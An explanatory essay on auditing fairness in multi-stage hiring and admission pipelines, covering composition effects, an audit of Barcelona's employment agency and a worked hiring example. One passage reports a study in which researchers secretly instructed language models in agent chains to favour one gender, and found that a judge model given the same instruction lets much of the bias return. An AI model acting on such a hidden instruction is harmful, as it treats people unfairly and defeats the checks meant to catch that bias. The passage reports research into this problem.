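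The order in which applicants are considered can cause a similar problem. Suppose ten people from group A have friends at a company, so they apply for its one open job before ten people from group B. Software gives each applicant a 50% chance of approval, and the employer hires the first person approved. Someone from group B gets the job only if the software rejects all ten people from group A, which happens about once in a thousand times. *Fair Sequential Selection Using Supervised Learning Models* (2021) likewise shows that a model with equal selection rates, or equal opportunity, can produce unfair selections when places are limited and applicants arrive one at a time. If the full list of applicants is available, *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) suggests shuffling it before applying a fair test.

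Their paper also covers people who get several chances. Suppose two colleges each admit everyone in group B with a probability of 75%. In group A, half of the applicants are certain to get in and half have a 50% chance, so the average is also 75%. If everyone applies to both colleges, the chance of at least one place is 93.75% in group B but only 87.5% in group A. Each college passes a comparison of admission rates on its own, but the two together fail it. However, the second college raises the weaker group A applicants' chance of a place from 50% to 75% and brings everyone's chances closer together. Dwork and Ilvento consider the group measure misleading here. They also show that parts which look unfair can form a fair system, so testing the parts separately can't establish whether the whole system is fair or unfair.

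### What a later stage can repair

Only people who pass one stage can be selected at the next. Suppose screening passes 80 of 100 qualified people in group A and 30 of 100 in group B. If the employer then hires 40 from group A, it could hire all 30 from group B and group B's hiring rate would still be only 0.75 of group A's. It could equalise the rates only by hiring 30 or fewer from group A. Even then, the 70 people in group B who failed the screening would gain nothing, which was the complaint in *Teal*.

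A later check must also be free of the fault it is meant to correct. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested this with chains of language models that predicted whether students would pass a course. The researchers secretly instructed some of the models to favour one gender in borderline cases. They then added a conventional statistical predictor and a judge model that decided when the two predictions disagreed. When only the predicting model was instructed to favour women, these additions cut the resulting shift in predictions by 74% on average. When all the language models had the instruction, including the judge, much of the bias could return. With Gemini 3, the shift was 0.366, compared with 0.077 when only the predicting model had the instruction.

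Wu and colleagues conclude that biases in a chain combine to more than their sum, but their own figures are mixed. In the version with the judge, when the course was mathematics and the instruction was to favour women, the combined shift exceeded the sum of the separate shifts in two of the five models and fell short of it in the other three. The case for an independent check is stronger, because a recruiter who shares the tool's prejudice can't be expected to correct its advice.

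One also cannot predict a group's bias from the biases of its members. In *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) had trios of language models discuss people's incomes or credit risk until they agreed. In one trio, the gap in accuracy between men and women was 0.108 to 0.115 for each model alone and at least 0.133 for the group. In another, the group's gap was smaller than any member's. Those income tests used only 488 people, so changes of about 0.02 could well be due to chance. Across all the trios, discussion typically reduced the accuracy gap by a few per cent, but in rare cases more than doubled it.

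### Barcelona's employment agency

Galdón-Clavell's audit of Barcelona's public employment agency is the fullest attempt to follow real candidates through every stage. Its roughly 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings run from September 2017 to September 2022. The agency, Barcelona Activa, uses a search platform called TalentClue to find candidates for employers, in seven stages:

| Stage | Who acts | What the agency lacked |
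|---|---|---|
| 1. Vacancy arrives | Employer | A documented check for discriminatory requirements |
| 2. Assignment | Agency gives the vacancy to one analyst | A way to compare analysts' decisions |
| 3. Search terms | Analyst | A record of the keywords |
| 4. Search | TalentClue, with the analyst's filters | The matching method, and a record of which filters analysts used |
| 5. Results | TalentClue | A list of the people left out |
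| 6. Shortlist | Analyst | Written criteria and reasons |
| 7. Interviews and hiring | Employer | Systematic information about the results |

Analysts could filter candidates by sex as well as age.

Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those recorded as hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. These shares imply that women's hiring rate was about 0.93 times men's. The shortlists, which analysts drew up, were less even:

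| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

Counting hires gives equal weight to a part-time job at €14,000 and a full-time one at €24,000. The platform matched women with vacancies whose minimum salary was on average €1,147 lower than men's, and women's average was lower in 15 of 20 sectors. In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0% of the matched candidates but 14.6% of the shortlist. Among people aged 46 to 55, the shortlisting ratio was 0.77.

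Some of this could happen even if nobody considered gender. Analysts shortlisted people with degrees or other higher qualifications about 40% less often than people with only a secondary certificate, perhaps because many vacancies were for basic jobs. Women were 58–62% of the candidates in several of the higher categories and 37% of those with a secondary certificate, so a preference against overqualified people would lower women's shortlisting rate.

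The gender gap in shortlisting shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to under 1.3 in 2022, while the overall rate fell from about 18% to 9%. A lower overall rate would by itself shrink the gap in percentage points, but the ratio of the lower group's rate to the higher group's also rose, from about 0.69 to 0.87, assuming roughly equal numbers of men and women. Galdón-Clavell can't tell whether the agency had become fairer or the mix of candidates and jobs had changed. An audit of either year alone would have been misleading about the other.

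The findings about smaller groups are weaker. Analysts shortlisted non-binary candidates at 0.295 times the rate for men, but there were only 285 such entries, of which about ten were shortlisted. None reached an employer, but only one or two would be expected to at the forwarding rate for Spanish candidates, about 0.5%. For candidates from outside the EU, Galdón-Clavell gives a forwarding rate of 0.077% and a group size of 242. These figures can't describe the same entries, because one person out of 242 would be 0.4%.

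### What the Barcelona records can support

The agency had no data on candidates' skills or experience, so nobody can test equal opportunity or say how much of each gap reflects differences in qualifications. Gender was missing from 24% of the records, which could matter for a ratio as close to the threshold as 0.786. If analysts had shortlisted 8.5% of the women in the mid-salary records with no gender listed, and the same share of men as elsewhere, the ratio would be about 0.81. The same person can also appear in many pairings, but the significance tests appear to treat each pairing as independent evidence, which would make the results look more certain than they are.

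Galdón-Clavell argues that women's preferences can't explain the gap in full-time jobs, because analysts chose which vacancies to match people with. This is too strong, since profiles might show what hours people want. She seems right to say elsewhere, more cautiously, that the data can't separate the effects of the candidate pool, the platform and the analysts. Zhao and Wei also conclude that a complete causal interpretation isn't possible, because data on qualifications and employer decisions are missing.

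The paper's central comparison is its most questionable step, because it treats employers' hiring decisions as the model's output. Galdón-Clavell says that a "model-output audit" would examine the near-equal hiring figures, and that an audit under New York's hiring law would therefore have cleared the system. But TalentClue's output is the list of profiles it returns, and nobody recorded whom it left out, so we don't know what a test of the model would have found. The hiring figures test the final result of the whole process, and they are weak evidence even of that, because the paper also states that the agency did not systematically collect employers' decisions after the shortlist.

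The audit gives good evidence that a balanced total can hide inequality at individual stages, and that poor records can prevent anyone from finding out why. It does not show what a test of the software alone would miss.

### Combining the three verdicts

An auditor who tests all three claims will get one of eight combinations of results. In the table, "pass" means the evidence supports the claim at the standard the organisation chose in advance.

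| Process | Recommendation | Decision | What it means | Who must act | What the organisation may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Pass | The audit found no failure on these claims | Owner of the whole process: repeat the tests after any change | All three results, with groups, dates and standards |
| Pass | Pass | Fail | A gap arose or grew after the advice, despite an impartial procedure | Head of the office that decides | The two passes, together with the failed decision result |
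| Pass | Fail | Pass | Officials offset the tool's gap | Tool's supplier and whoever set the threshold; officials keep reviewing | Fair decisions, with a warning that they depend on human review |
| Pass | Fail | Fail | The tool's gap survived review, or officials added their own | Supplier and threshold-setter, then the head of the deciding office | A fair procedure only, with both failures |
| Fail | Pass | Pass | Results were even this time despite a faulty procedure | Whoever runs the faulty step, such as data entry or appeals | Even results, with the fault and the date for fixing it |
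| Fail | Pass | Fail | Officials may have applied rules unevenly after even advice | Head of the deciding office; owner of the faulty step | Even recommendations only, with both failures |
| Fail | Fail | Pass | Officials offset uneven advice, which may have come from bad records | Owner of the records and the tool's supplier | Even decisions, with both failures and the reliance on review |
| Fail | Fail | Fail | No stage supports a claim of fairness | Senior manager: consider suspending the process and reopening cases | The failures and the remedy, with no claim of fairness |

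The explanations are starting points, because the tool can still cause a failure that appears only in the decision column, for instance by recommending weaker candidates from one group.

Auditors often lack evidence for one of the three columns, and they can easily mistake a nonsignificant result from a weak test for a pass. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (Subasi and Chudziak, 2026) used 790 clips to audit a system that flags harmful TikTok videos. The system reads only the first 64 word fragments in each clip, and Vietnamese text breaks into more fragments, so it read a median of 57% of the text in Vietnamese clips and 76% in English ones. This difference was narrowly significant. At the decision stage, the system wrongly flagged 17% of harmless clips whose language it could not identify and 9% of harmless English clips. That difference was not significant, but with only 12 harmless clips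 in the unidentified group, the test had about an 11% chance of detecting a gap of that size.

"No significant gap" would therefore have been a poor reason to enter a pass. But Subasi and Chudziak also haven't shown that the lost text changed any decisions, so the auditor should enter "not settled", with the number of cases, and consider both rows that remain possible. At Barcelona's agency, a claim that analysts used written criteria would fail, because there were none. Shortlisting for mid-salary and full-time jobs would fail a standard of 0.80. TalentClue's recommendations are untested. Whether they would pass or fail, the agency has to give its analysts criteria, and it can't publish any reassurance about the search results until it has a list of the people left out.

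### Who has to act

In the CV example, the screener and the interviewer each did well by their own standard, but nobody was responsible for the result. Somebody therefore has to be responsible for the whole process, usually the organisation that makes the final decision, because it knows what the job or loan requires. It should tell everyone at the earlier stages which qualification counts and collect the results from every stage.

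Zhao and Wei point out that the phrase "human in the loop" doesn't assign responsibility to anyone. They want a record for each stage of who owns the requirements, who can change a score or filter, who approves actions such as rejections, and how a candidate can contest the data. The reviewer needs authority to ask for more information or stop the process. They present this as a design to be tested and have not shown that it improves hiring.

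Galdón-Clavell's recommendations divide the work in a similar way. Agencies should record search terms and analysts' reasons, let analysts question exclusionary requirements before they search, and set thresholds at which someone must investigate a gap. Public bodies should also buy a system only if the supplier provides the documents and data that an independent audit needs. This requirement matters most when the supplier keeps its method secret, because the agency can't fix a filter it can't inspect.

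Suppliers may have legal reasons to cooperate. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells screening software to employers, must face class-action claims of bias against Black applicants, women and older workers. The ruling doesn't establish that the software discriminated.

### The verdict on the running example

The hiring tool's employer passes on process and on recommendation (a ratio of 0.93) but fails on decision (0.74, against a standard of 0.80).

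Multiplying the stage ratios doesn't quite reproduce the 0.74. Recruiters followed 80% of recommendations in group A and 60% in group B, a ratio of 0.75, and 0.93 × 0.75 is 0.70. The results differ because recruiters also invited 35 people in group A and 36 in group B whom the tool had not recommended. Bower and colleagues' third assumption would rule out such invitations. An auditor can multiply ratios along a pipeline only if nobody can re-enter after being dropped.

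The head of recruitment has to act first, since most of the gap arose after the tool's advice. The employer needed 220 invitations in group B to reach a ratio of 0.80 and made 204. It could meet that standard by inviting any 16 more people from the group, but this might be unlawful, and it would not help qualified applicants if the employer picked the wrong 16. A better remedy is for a second recruiter to reread all the recommended applications that did not lead to an invitation, 60 in group A and 112 in group B, by the same criteria. If this added 6 people in group A and 40 in group B, the ratio would rise to 244/281, or 0.87.

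The employer can't rely on interviews to correct unequal shortlisting. Recruiters invited 220 of the 400 qualified people in group A to interview, and 180 of the 400 in group B. If the employer hires half of those invited from each group, 110 and 90 qualified people get jobs. To equalise the numbers at 110, interviewers would have to hire 61% of the qualified people they met from group B and 50% from group A. Even then, the 220 qualified people in group B who never had an interview would have no chance of being hired.

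Until it has fixed the problem, the employer could publish this:

> Between January and June, our tool recommended interviews for applicants in group B at 0.93 times the rate for group A. Recruiters invited group B applicants at 0.74 times the group A rate, below our standard of 0.80. All applicants could correct their forms, but many of those we surveyed did not know this. A second recruiter is now reviewing every recommended application that did not lead to an invitation.

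If the employer published only the first sentence, the statement would be true, but most readers would assume that applicants in the two groups had similar chances of an interview. The employer should also repeat all three tests if it raises the tool's threshold to 80 next year, because the recommendation would then probably fail too.
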